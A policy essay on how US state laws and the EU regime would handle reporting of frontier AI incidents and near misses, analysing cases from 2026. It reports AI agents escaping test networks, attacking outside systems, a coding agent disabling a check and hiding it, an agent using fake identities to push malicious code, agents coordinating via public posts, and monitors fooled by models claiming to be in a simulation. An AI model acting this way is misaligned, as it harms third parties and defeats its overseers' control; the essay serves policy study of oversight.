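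The answers would also be difficult to check. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because their published safety frameworks give others a record to hold them to. This seems optimistic, since a record only helps once someone discovers that it is wrong. They also describe a better check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their strongest in-house models, and METR then compared the risks of internal deployment at the four companies. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

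### Five invented events

The table applies the incident reporting rules to five invented events, each involving an unreleased model. It assumes that all three state laws are in force and that the company is a large frontier developer that builds its models partly in New York, sells some of them in the EU and has signed the Code. California, New York and Illinois share a column because they use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, so incidents that the definition doesn't cover are likely to go unreported across the country.

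| Event | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable: the theft must result in "death or bodily injury" | Probably reportable: the Code lists the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, though the Act's own list of harms does not |
| An agent in a training run reaches an outside service and does no damage | Not reportable: there is no injury or catastrophic harm, and no sign of "deceptive techniques" | Not reportable: none of the Act's four kinds of harm has occurred |
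| An internal coding agent disables a check and hides this from staff | Uncertain: this is deception, but it must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Not reportable: none of the four kinds of harm has occurred |
| An internal agent destroys the company's own data | Almost certainly not reportable: nobody is hurt, and the damage is very unlikely to exceed $1 billion | Uncertain: this could be serious harm to property, but the Act may not cover the model |
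| An agent in an evaluation gets out and reads a third party's files | Not reportable, unless the agent also deceived its developer | Uncertain: the Code lists cyberattacks, but the Act may not cover testing, and reading files may not be a listed harm |

None of the five events is clearly reportable anywhere. A company could mention any of them in its quarterly summary, but only if it thought the event relevant to its assessment of catastrophic risk.

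The theft of the weights would probably have been reportable under an earlier version of SB 53. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments added the condition about death or injury. Illinois kept that condition in *Public Act 104-0538*.

Some thefts may be reportable another way. SB 53 counts "intangible property" as property, so the theft of weights worth more than $1 billion might meet its threshold for catastrophic harm. But the model itself must have done something on the law's list, such as stealing or evading its developer's control. This requirement excludes theft by humans but might cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server. The company could still argue that it had lost nothing, since it kept the original.

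The training run resembles what OpenAI's agents did in May 2026. If the agent had disguised its traffic to get past a filter, the company would have to consider whether this was deception. The exception for evaluations would not help the company much, because ordinary training isn't designed to make a model deceive anyone. But it would be hard to show that one visit to an outside service had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. In the EU, access that causes no harm is not a serious incident at any stage of a model's lifecycle.

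Whether the coding agent's action is reportable depends on what the check was for. If it was a routine test for bugs in the company's website, switching it off would have hidden poor work but hardly weakened the company's control over the model. If the check was a monitor that stops agents from giving themselves administrator accounts, the case for reporting would be much stronger. This is the only one of the five events for which the state laws are more demanding than the EU's, because the states don't require deception to have caused harm.

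SB 53 doesn't require the damaged property to belong to someone else, so a loss could count even when an agent destroys its own company's data. If an agent deleted the only copy of a model that had cost over $1 billion to train, the loss could be large enough. But the agent would also have to be attacking the company's systems or evading its control, and an agent that misunderstood an instruction to free up disk space would be doing neither. The EU's phrase "serious harm to property" doesn't specify an owner either. Officials would have good reason to be interested in such losses, even if they may feel that these are the company's own business, because the same company might sell an agent with the same fault to a hospital.

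The evaluation agent resembles Claude in Anthropic's three break-ins. In the EU, whether the incident had to be reported would depend partly on whose files they were, since the medical records of thousands of Europeans would make a stronger case for reporting than an American firm's source code. In the three states, the contents of the files would make no difference.

### Would reporting discourage testing?

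Developers run many tests to make a model fail. Their staff may spend weeks trying to get it to lie, sabotage code or break out of a practice network, so that they find its weaknesses before a customer or criminal does. If companies had to report every such failure to the government, they would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Kwon and Casper warn that poorly designed rules could discourage useful experiments. Charnock and colleagues are similarly concerned that disclosure could lead developers to avoid examining their own practices too closely, in case they had to publish what they found.

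The objection to reporting everything a model does in a test is serious, but the law could treat what a model does inside the test environment differently from the effects it has outside. Suppose a company runs 10,000 trials in which a model tries to hack an imaginary bank on a closed network, and the model succeeds in 3,000. The company has learned something about the model and no outsider has been affected, so it need not report each success. If the model reaches a real bank in one further trial, the company should report that trial, because the bank never agreed to take part and the company did not need to involve it to learn what it wanted to know.

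A duty to report only incidents with outside effects would probably produce few reports. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, about one in 23,500. Other companies' tests may go wrong more often, but reporting such cases would still take little work compared with running the tests.

The duty to report would be more useful if it covered effects on any live system that was not part of the test, including the developer's own. The internal service that OpenAI's agents had taken over by 5 July was part of the company's own infrastructure, not one of the targets it had set up for the test. If the duty covered only effects on other organisations, OpenAI would not have had to report the takeover, even though it was one of the clearest warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

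This distinction doesn't work for internal deployment, because a coding agent doing real work has no test environment to stay inside. A law would need another way to separate serious incidents from everyday mistakes. But the objection about discouraging tests is weaker there. Companies use coding agents to get work done, not to provoke failures, and are unlikely to stop using them because they might occasionally have to report an incident.

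A harder problem is that a company can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. Anthropic discovered its break-ins only because it went back through old records, and a company that never did this might honestly say it had nothing to report. The state deadlines make this worse because they start when a developer discovers an incident or has facts that suggest one. Charnock and colleagues think developers would be more open to scrutiny if outside reviewers kept their findings confidential. Confidentiality would reduce embarrassment, but developers would still fear being fined.

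The laws go some way towards requiring companies to look for incidents. The EU requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them, and SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow their own procedures. But both duties cover only the same narrow classes of incident as the reporting rules, so a company could comply without searching its test records for break-ins that hurt nobody.

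## Should near misses be reported?

In most of the 2026 cases, agents did something alarming, but a safeguard, luck or an alert human limited the harm. Laws that require reports only after serious harm will keep missing such events. Advocates of near-miss reporting usually argue that near misses are far more common than accidents, that they have the same causes, and that a company can report one without admitting that it hurt anybody. All these claims need some qualification when applied to frontier AI.

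### Are near misses more common than accidents?

Hospitals report near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

The hospital study implies between four and five harmless incidents for every harmful one, far fewer than 300. The figure of 300 comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and proposed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew this as a pyramid, and some concluded that shrinking the bottom would shrink the top in proportion. Critics object that the ratio varies between workplaces and that fatal accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so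 a chemical plant could halve the number of sprained ankles without making an explosion any less likely.

Nobody can calculate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes for frontier AI, because no known incident has come close to the disasters that SB 53 describes. A regulator therefore can't use the number of near misses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Because catastrophes will, with luck, be too rare to study, the case for reporting near misses depends only on the weaker claim that they happen often enough to learn from.

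The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed a good example in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

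In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people files and messages meant to make them, or their AI coding tools, run harmful code. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July, when data started leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour.

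AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so a regulator that considered only actual harm would have had nothing to examine. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

The best evidence for AI comes from comparing the summer's cases. OpenAI's test accidentally included impossible tasks, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic (2026) said it had never tested how its models behave when an exercise has no intended solution within its scope and mixes signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added such a test. Three organisations therefore separately met much the same hazard. If the first to notice it had told the others,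 they could have checked their own tasks for it.

Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly, so fixing the tasks wouldn't have been enough. Other testers would want to know that too.

Anthropic's incidents also shared another cause, an internet connection that should have been closed in environments that the same contractor had built. The company disclosed three incidents in July, and the assessment adds a fourth. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A report in January could have prevented the other three, but a reporting duty alone would not have helped, because nobody noticed the break-in until August, when Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR and found a set that its first search had missed.

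Even in aviation, people have long disagreed about whether an airline's incidents predict its accidents, and the statistical evidence for American carriers has been thin. This is a good reason not to treat the number of reports as a safety score, but a much weaker objection to reading individual reports, since an engineer can learn about an open connection from just one.

The claim that near misses share causes with disasters is weakest when the disaster is of a different kind from the near misses. Officials could read many reports of agents escaping from test networks and still learn little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

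Near misses can also show what prevented an accident. Geuther and Ancel, two NASA researchers, studied which last lines of defence had worked in more than 400 incidents that ended well, using reports aviation staff had filed in 2015. A similar study of AISI's case would find a maintainer who read the code carefully and a member of the public who opened it in an isolated environment because it looked suspicious. Neither worked for AISI or a frontier developer. A developer should be more worried by this than if one of its own filters had stopped the same attempt, because it cannot count on strangers being careful next time.

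### Can a company report one without admitting harm?

A company usually faces less legal risk from a near miss than from an incident that caused harm, since there may be no victim to sue it. But to report the near miss, it still has to disclose, for example, that its monitoring failed or that it connected a test to the internet by mistake. Customers and investors might care about that just as much.

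Companies may also not know whether an event was harmless when they first describe it. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached a company's database, and only later disclosed that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic also changed its view of the causes. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure, largely because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had behaved recklessly. It now regrets making such strong claims about what Claude believed.

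If a near-miss rule let companies report only events they were sure had caused no harm, they would have to wait for this kind of analysis before reporting. Letting them report quickly and correct the account later would be more useful.

### What happened in aviation, rail, nuclear power and medicine?

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is the model most often proposed for AI. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report voluntarily, NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish them. According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975, about 40,000 a year, and has found hazards that no other source had revealed. The system's record is good evidence that people will report when they feel safe doing so, but weaker evidence that the reports reduced accidents, because aircraft,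 training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

The FAA also has its own programmes for particular groups of workers. The Aviation Safety Action Program, which began in 1997, responds to reports with corrective action instead of punishment, according to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*. The airline or repair company is a partner in the programme, usually alongside a labour organisation.

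Protection from punishment doesn't make people report everything. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a study of 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe, found that the number of reports depended on the type of mistake. Opportunities to learn were especially scarce when a pilot's poor decision had caused the incident. AI companies might be similarly selective. They would find it easier to report a gap in a firewall than to report that on-call staff saw no need to stop a test after an alert, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

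Railways copied NASA's system with much less success. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and that some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA ran this system too, so having a trusted organisation in charge was not enough to make it succeed.

American nuclear plants must report some near misses. They have to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within hours of certain events, such as an automatic emergency shutdown, even if no radiation has escaped. Operators can tell immediately whether a shutdown has happened, without estimating how close they came to a meltdown. This is a useful precedent for AI, where companies and officials may argue for months about how much an event increased the risk of catastrophe.

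Experience in medicine suggests that voluntary reporting is unreliable. Doctors and patients report only a small minority of the side effects they see. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database, come from device manufacturers, which must report by law. Busy people who often don't report actual harm are unlikely to report near misses more reliably.

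### What carries over to a few AI developers?

AI companies have a large advantage over airlines and hospitals because computers can record nearly everything an AI agent does, whereas a pilot has to remember a near miss and decide to write it down. OpenAI has used a monitoring system to check its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, the company says the system flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, plus some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

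Monitoring can still miss the worst cases. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its old incidents, those that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. A separate set of monitors, which can block an agent while it is working, caught the behaviour reliably. An authority that received reports only of what a company's monitors had flagged would miss the same incidents they did, so it would still want reports from employees.

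NASA's promise of anonymity would be hard to copy for frontier AI. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among many thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that anyone in the industry could probably guess which company a detailed report was about. NASA also protects individuals, who might lose their licence or job, and a large company that has run careless tests has a weaker claim to the same protection. A confidential channel for the company's engineers would be a closer equivalent, but Wei and Heim note that the AI industry has almost no unions to help run one.

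Wei and Heim also expect competition to discourage AI companies from sharing information voluntarily. Because there are so few frontier developers, each refusal matters more than it does on the railways. If one of five developers stayed out of a voluntary system, officials might not hear about a fifth of the industry's near misses, or more if that company had the most to hide.

### Six runs in 141,006, or 10 in 122?

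Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 4 in 100,000. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about 8 in 100. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, but its tests weren't necessarily that much more dangerous.

Anthropic counted only cases in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. The most serious attempts in AISI's test failed, so AISI's total might be close to zero by Anthropic's standard.

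The conditions also differed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that its models reached the internet because of a mistake, whereas AISI had given access on purpose. Anthropic had also told its models that they had no access. Claude may therefore have been able to attack somebody outside in far fewer than 141,006 runs. BTW Media similarly calls that figure "the scope of a review, not a universal failure rate", because the runs varied in model, test and configuration.

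AISI's result depends heavily on which models it tested. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. All the unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must have involved Mythos 5. That is 21% of its runs, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs also were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

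Anthropic's figures show how much an incident rate depends on the number of transcripts counted. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, thousands of times lower than the July rate for almost the same set of break-ins. A company could make its record look better by adding millions of harmless transcripts. Regulators should compare rates only when companies have run the same test under the same conditions.

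### How many reports would an agency receive?

If five developers had to report near misses, the number of reports would depend mostly on what triggered a report. The figures from 2026 allow a rough estimate for each of three possible triggers.

The broadest definition of a near miss is any attempt by a model to exceed its permissions. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring system raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in five months, from tens of millions of internal coding sessions, and none at the highest level. That is about 2,400 a year, or 12,000 if four other companies each had as many. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately provoking the models, and excluding those would lower the total. Including attempts made during training and evaluation would raise it, probably by more. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*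 reports that every frontier model AISI had tested for cheating had cheated.

It can also be hard to tell what a model had permission to do. AISI said it had not told the models to avoid the internet, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported ambiguities in how each side had expected the tests to run. Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems Claude could attack, and Claude Opus 4.7 assumed it was allowed to attack a company it had identified as real.

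A narrower trigger is any exit from a test environment. Public accounts covering January to July 2026 describe about three connected episodes of this kind at OpenAI (the unauthorised internet access in May, the Hugging Face attack and the post on GitHub) and four at Anthropic. At that rate, five companies would report about 30 a year. They would probably find more once they had to look, so 100 might be a safer number to plan for. This trigger would miss AISI's case, because the agents used a connection AISI had given them and did not break out of their test environment.

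The remaining trigger is contact with a third party. If it covers only unauthorised contact, the total is again probably between 30 and 100, because most exits led to contact with somebody. This trigger would also cover AISI's case and the agents on DseWiki. Without the word "unauthorised", it would be unworkable, because an agent contacts a third party whenever it opens a web page. In Anthropic's wider search, 9.2 million transcripts contained signs of internet access, such as a public web address. Even if only one in a hundred involved real contact, that would be 92,000 reports from one company.

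All these estimates except the 12,000, which counts individual alerts, assume that a company sends one report for each connected episode. The table shows how much the total for a single episode could change under other ways of counting.

| Episode | Counted as one event | Counted in smaller units |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 1 report | About 700, one for each agent that took part |
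| AISI's hacking challenge | 1 report | 10, one for each run, or 19, one for each action |
| Anthropic's internal research model | 1 report | About 9,000, one for each target it scanned |

The choice of trigger affects how much time a small agency has to investigate. If each report took an hour, 12,000 reports a year would occupy about seven full-time staff, who would have no time to investigate anything. If each took a full day, the agency would need more than 50 people. With 100 reports a year, a team of five could spend about two weeks of one person's time on each. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) that the federal AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, and that states have even fewer resources.

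Aviation handles larger numbers of reports partly by keeping many of them inside the company. Staff at Xiamen Airlines submitted 21,365 voluntary safety reports in 2024, which led to 7,879 corrective actions, according to IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice*. An airline can act on a report of a confusing manual much faster than a regulator could. An AI company is likewise best placed to handle most of the 12,000 alerts, as long as somebody there reads them and keeps the records.

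### Voluntary or compulsory?

A voluntary system would be easier to start and would probably produce franker reports. Wei and Heim find that most near-miss systems are voluntary, and that researchers agree people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses. Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reporting only for narrowly defined, severe events, at least at first, with voluntary reporting for the rest. They warn that broad or ambiguous duties could discourage people from taking part or overwhelm the system with poor data. International aviation rules also combine the two. According to the guide *Safety Occurrence Reporting*, they require countries to run a compulsory system covering actual and potential hazards, and encourage them to add a voluntary one for information the first misses.

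AI developers' record in 2026 gives little reason to rely on voluntary reporting alone. OpenAI's agents accessed the internet without authorisation in May, but the company published nothing about it until after the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers have disclosed little or nothing. Some evidence from cybersecurity suggests that mandatory reporting works. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to attorneys general, which found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. The same study shows that where a loophole exempted encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key.

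Too many reports would damage either kind of system. Antonio Cortés, an aviation safety consultant quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, says employees often care most about whether a report will lead to "meaningful action". The railway companies that left their scheme seem to have agreed. If an agency collected 12,000 reports and answered none, engineers would soon stop writing careful ones.

On this evidence, companies should have to report near misses that reach somebody else's live systems, because there would be few of them and outsiders bear the risk. They should also have to report exits that contact nobody, which are about as rare and were the earliest warning at OpenAI. Attempts that a safeguard stops inside a test are better left to company records and voluntary reports, at least until an agency has the staff to use them. Companies should be penalized for hiding a near miss rather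 than for having one. Reporting promptly would then be safer for a company than keeping quiet, but only if a company that kept quiet had a real chance of being caught.

A narrow duty would miss some important warnings, such as an agent that tries to escape every week and always fails. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan for changing thresholds over time, which would be sensible here. An agency that received 30 reports in a year would have room to ask for more. It would have little experience elsewhere to draw on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

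## How could a wider reporting duty be written?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, California's governor and members of both parties in Congress all proposed wider incident reporting. OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters. The state published its response, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would create a federal reporting duty and displace the state laws.

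Wei and Heim list seven choices that shape any reporting system: its goal, who reports to whom, which type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report arrives. The 2026 proposals differ most on how close to harm an event must come. A law also needs a deadline, penalties and protection for employees who speak up, a subject Wei and Heim deliberately leave out.

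### Which events should trigger a report?

OpenAI's proposal is the narrowest. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The word "could" may cover failed attempts, which the EU's definition leaves out. But the definition requires a threat to both the controls and the information, so it might not apply if an agent broke into a clinic's booking system and deleted every appointment without reading any. It also leaves out damage to the developer's own systems.

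Newsom's order and the FRONTIER Act both use the idea of losing control. The federal bill would require developers to report a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

"Loss of control" is ambiguous, though. In one sense, OpenAI lost control of its agents as soon as they left their closed network, but in another it kept control throughout, because its staff could have ended the test at any time and on 27 June saw no need to. A company deciding whether to file a report would be tempted to use the second meaning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that nobody has agreed how to measure loss of control. It compares the term "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident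 four years later.

A trigger based on effects would avoid this argument. The law could require a report whenever an agent that the developer was running accessed, changed or disrupted a live outside system without permission from the system's owner or the developer. Engineers could usually tell from their logs whether this had happened, without first judging the agent's intent or how much it had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

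The words "that the developer was running" would keep the duty manageable, because customers run far more agents than any developer could investigate. But an attack by a customer's agent would remain reportable only under the existing, much higher thresholds.

A case from July shows how much these triggers differ. According to *Profitable Panic*, a commentary arguing that the press exaggerates AI incidents, an Anthropic model in automated testing sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a website in Philadelphia, but a spam filter caught it. The table applies each trigger to this and four other events.

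| Event | OpenAI's wording | Loss of control, no harm needed | Effect on an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Claude enters a company's database | Covered | Uncertain: Claude was doing the task it had been given, over a connection left open by mistake | Covered |
| OpenAI's agents fill DseWiki with messages | Mostly not covered: anyone could edit the site, and the posts exposed nothing confidential | Uncertain | Covered, because OpenAI had not authorised the posts |
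| A model sends police a false tip | Not covered | Uncertain | Covered |
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal service | Not covered: there is no third party | Probably covered | Not covered unless the law includes the developer's own live systems |

The trigger based on effects gives the clearest answers, but companies would have to report some trivial events, such as one false tip that lands in a spam folder. Police might care if a model sent hundreds of them.

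### Have legislators tried a wider definition before?

California's legislature passed one in 2024, in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident. It defined this as an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm" in one of four ways:

- the model acted on its own, "other than at the request of a user";
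- someone stole, leaked or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped;
- the developer's technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or enable a critical harm.

New York's legislature passed a very similar list in June 2025, in the first version of the RAISE Act. Sidhu and colleagues note that the act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The list required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the harm itself didn't have to happen. The later rewrite replaced this definition with California's.

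Much of SB 1047's definition fits the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, and the controls that should have kept them on a closed network had failed. The definition didn't require deception, so nobody would have had to decide whether the agents falsified their transcripts to fool OpenAI or to get a better score.

OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, which under SB 1047 generally meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Companies can make much the same argument about "materially increased catastrophic risk" in SB 53. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack, and perhaps Anthropic's break-ins too, but this isn't certain. A new law that copied SB 1047's definition would be open to the same dispute.

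SB 1047 contained much more than reporting, so its veto is weak evidence that a wide reporting duty is politically impossible. According to CalMatters, the bill would also have required outside audits, a way to shut models down and clearer legal liability. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine approaches to frontier AI, describes the shutdown requirement as one of the bill's most controversial parts. It found that, as of June 2026, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. California's November report later recommended giving the state the power to shut models down.

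### When should the deadline start?

The November report would give companies 48 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters. Companies would have to report up to 13 days sooner. But the date the deadline is counted from can matter more. In the Hugging Face case, the possible dates of discovery span almost eight weeks. If a company can choose the last of them, a shorter deadline won't achieve much.

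SB 53 doesn't define "discover". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises companies' lawyers to define it themselves. This is sensible for a company, but it lets the company decide when its deadline begins.

Legislators could fix part of this by adopting New York's reasonable-belief standard, and the rest by specifying whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's reporting clock would arguably have started in late May if any employee's or contractor's knowledge were enough, but it might not have started until July if only senior managers' knowledge counted. Counting everyone's knowledge would be hard on a company where one junior engineer had a vague suspicion, but it would also give the company a strong reason to get such suspicions to someone who could judge them.

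A 48-hour report will often be wrong. Anthropic was still changing its account of its break-ins weeks after disclosing them. The law should therefore treat the first report as a notice and penalise companies for delay or dishonesty, but not for honest mistakes they later correct.

The notice should also go to whoever owns the affected system. *Profitable Panic* says that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had accessed non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal. Anthropic discovered the false murder tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. A 48-hour rule would have required it to tell them by 30 September.

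### Who should receive the report?

California's legislators changed who would receive incident reports under SB 53. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes a draft under which companies would have reported to the attorney general, who would also have enforced the law. By the committee's later analysis, the bill sent reports to the state's emergency agency. An emergency agency can coordinate a response at night, and companies may report to it more openly than to a prosecutor.

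However, the separation is limited, because Cal OES may pass reports to the attorney general. In the same week that California published its November report, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A company lawyer who knows this will probably write reports to Cal OES as if the attorney general will read them too.

Cal OES also needs people who can quickly tell whether a report is urgent. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. One of its writers, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES. The report also says California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which would be difficult under the current definition.

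Contractors, customers and the owners of affected websites may also have something to report, not just developers. Wei and Heim describe two ways to include them. One is to run separate systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. The other is to run one system with different forms for different people, like MedWatch, the US database for problems with medicines and medical devices. A single portal with several forms makes more sense for frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and a website owner may not know whether the agent on their site came from training, a test or a product.

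### What should the report contain?

The FRONTIER Act would make more incidents reportable without requiring much more information about each one. Like SB 53, it would require reports to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and it would leave the rest to later regulation. If California copied this approach, Cal OES might receive many more reports with too little detail for anyone to learn from.

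Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template, and their account of what companies need to record suggests what the template should include. Besides the log of what the agent did, investigators need to know which safeguards the company had documented, who oversaw the system and how staff were supposed to escalate a problem. In OpenAI's case, these organisational details would have been particularly revealing because they would have covered the 27 June decision to let the test continue.

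Nobody can answer all of these questions in 48 hours. The first notice could be limited to urgent facts:

- which outside systems the agent reached, and whether it is still running;
- who else may be affected, and whether anyone has told them;
- whether the model was in training, evaluation, internal use or public release.

A full account could follow within, say, 30 days. The form could mark each cause as "known" or "potential", as in a classification of AI failures that Sidhu and colleagues discuss. Anthropic could then have listed operational failure as a potential cause in July and revised it later without seeming to contradict itself.

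Records that contain users' conversations raise privacy problems, but most records from training and evaluation don't. A company could send the agency extracts and keep the full logs until the agency asked for them.

### Who should be able to read it?

A report on how an agent escaped its test environment could help attackers exploit the same flaw. On 5 July OpenAI found that its agents had exploited a flaw in internal software, and it told the software's vendor the next day. A public report describing the flaw at that time would have put the software's other users at risk before the vendor had a fix. The agency's files could also leak or attract hackers.

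This is a good reason to delay publication and leave out technical instructions, but not to keep the whole event secret. The agency could publish a short entry 90 days after each report, giving the company's name, the date, the model's stage, the kind of system affected and whether its owner knew. None of this would help an attacker, and a company could ask for more time if a flaw had not yet been fixed. The agency should also collect only what it needs, since an official can understand that an agent used a stolen password without receiving the password.

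Companies may object that naming them would punish those that report honestly. But there are so few frontier developers that leaving out the names would hide little. If every developer had to report the same events, honest companies would at least not be the only ones named.

### Can a report be used against the company?

In the United States, companies can't refuse to report an incident by claiming the constitutional right against self-incrimination, because only people have that right. An engineer who feared prosecution could still claim it, so the law should make the company responsible for the report instead of any one employee. Even for individuals, the right doesn't rule out every duty to report. In 1971 the Supreme Court upheld a California law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names, even though doing so could help convict them.

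A company's lawyers may make its reports vague, but legislators can reduce this risk in several ways. The EU's Code of Practice offers the least protection, recognising that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The 2022 US federal law on cyberattacks offers more. Regulators generally cannot penalise a company using information they obtained solely from its report, and nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit. Some aviation programmes go further still by sparing people punishment for mistakes they report promptly.

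The protection in the cyberattack law suits frontier developers best. It would protect the text of the report but not shield the company from liability for its conduct. If Hugging Face wanted to sue OpenAI, it could still ask a court for OpenAI's logs, use its own records and question OpenAI's staff. Full immunity would be harder to justify, because a company that ran a careless test could escape liability to a victim by filing a report.

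Companies also need a reason to report when they would prefer not to. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and a smaller share for a larger one. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, had a stronger penalty. Large developers that failed to comply could have faced up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

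A daily penalty also gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to report late rather than never. Under a fixed penalty, the company may decide that it has nothing more to lose by staying silent. After 30 days, the maximum penalty under the draft would have been $30 million, which is 6% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold.

### Which employees should the law protect?

A company that hides an incident may be caught only because an employee reports it. SB 53 protects staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). That protection might not cover the on-call engineer who receives an alert, or the researcher who happens to read a strange transcript.

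The law gives the employees it does cover fairly strong protection. They can sue if their employer retaliates, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). According to Mondaq, once an employee has shown a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Companies must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 adds that employees' reports are exempt from public records requests.

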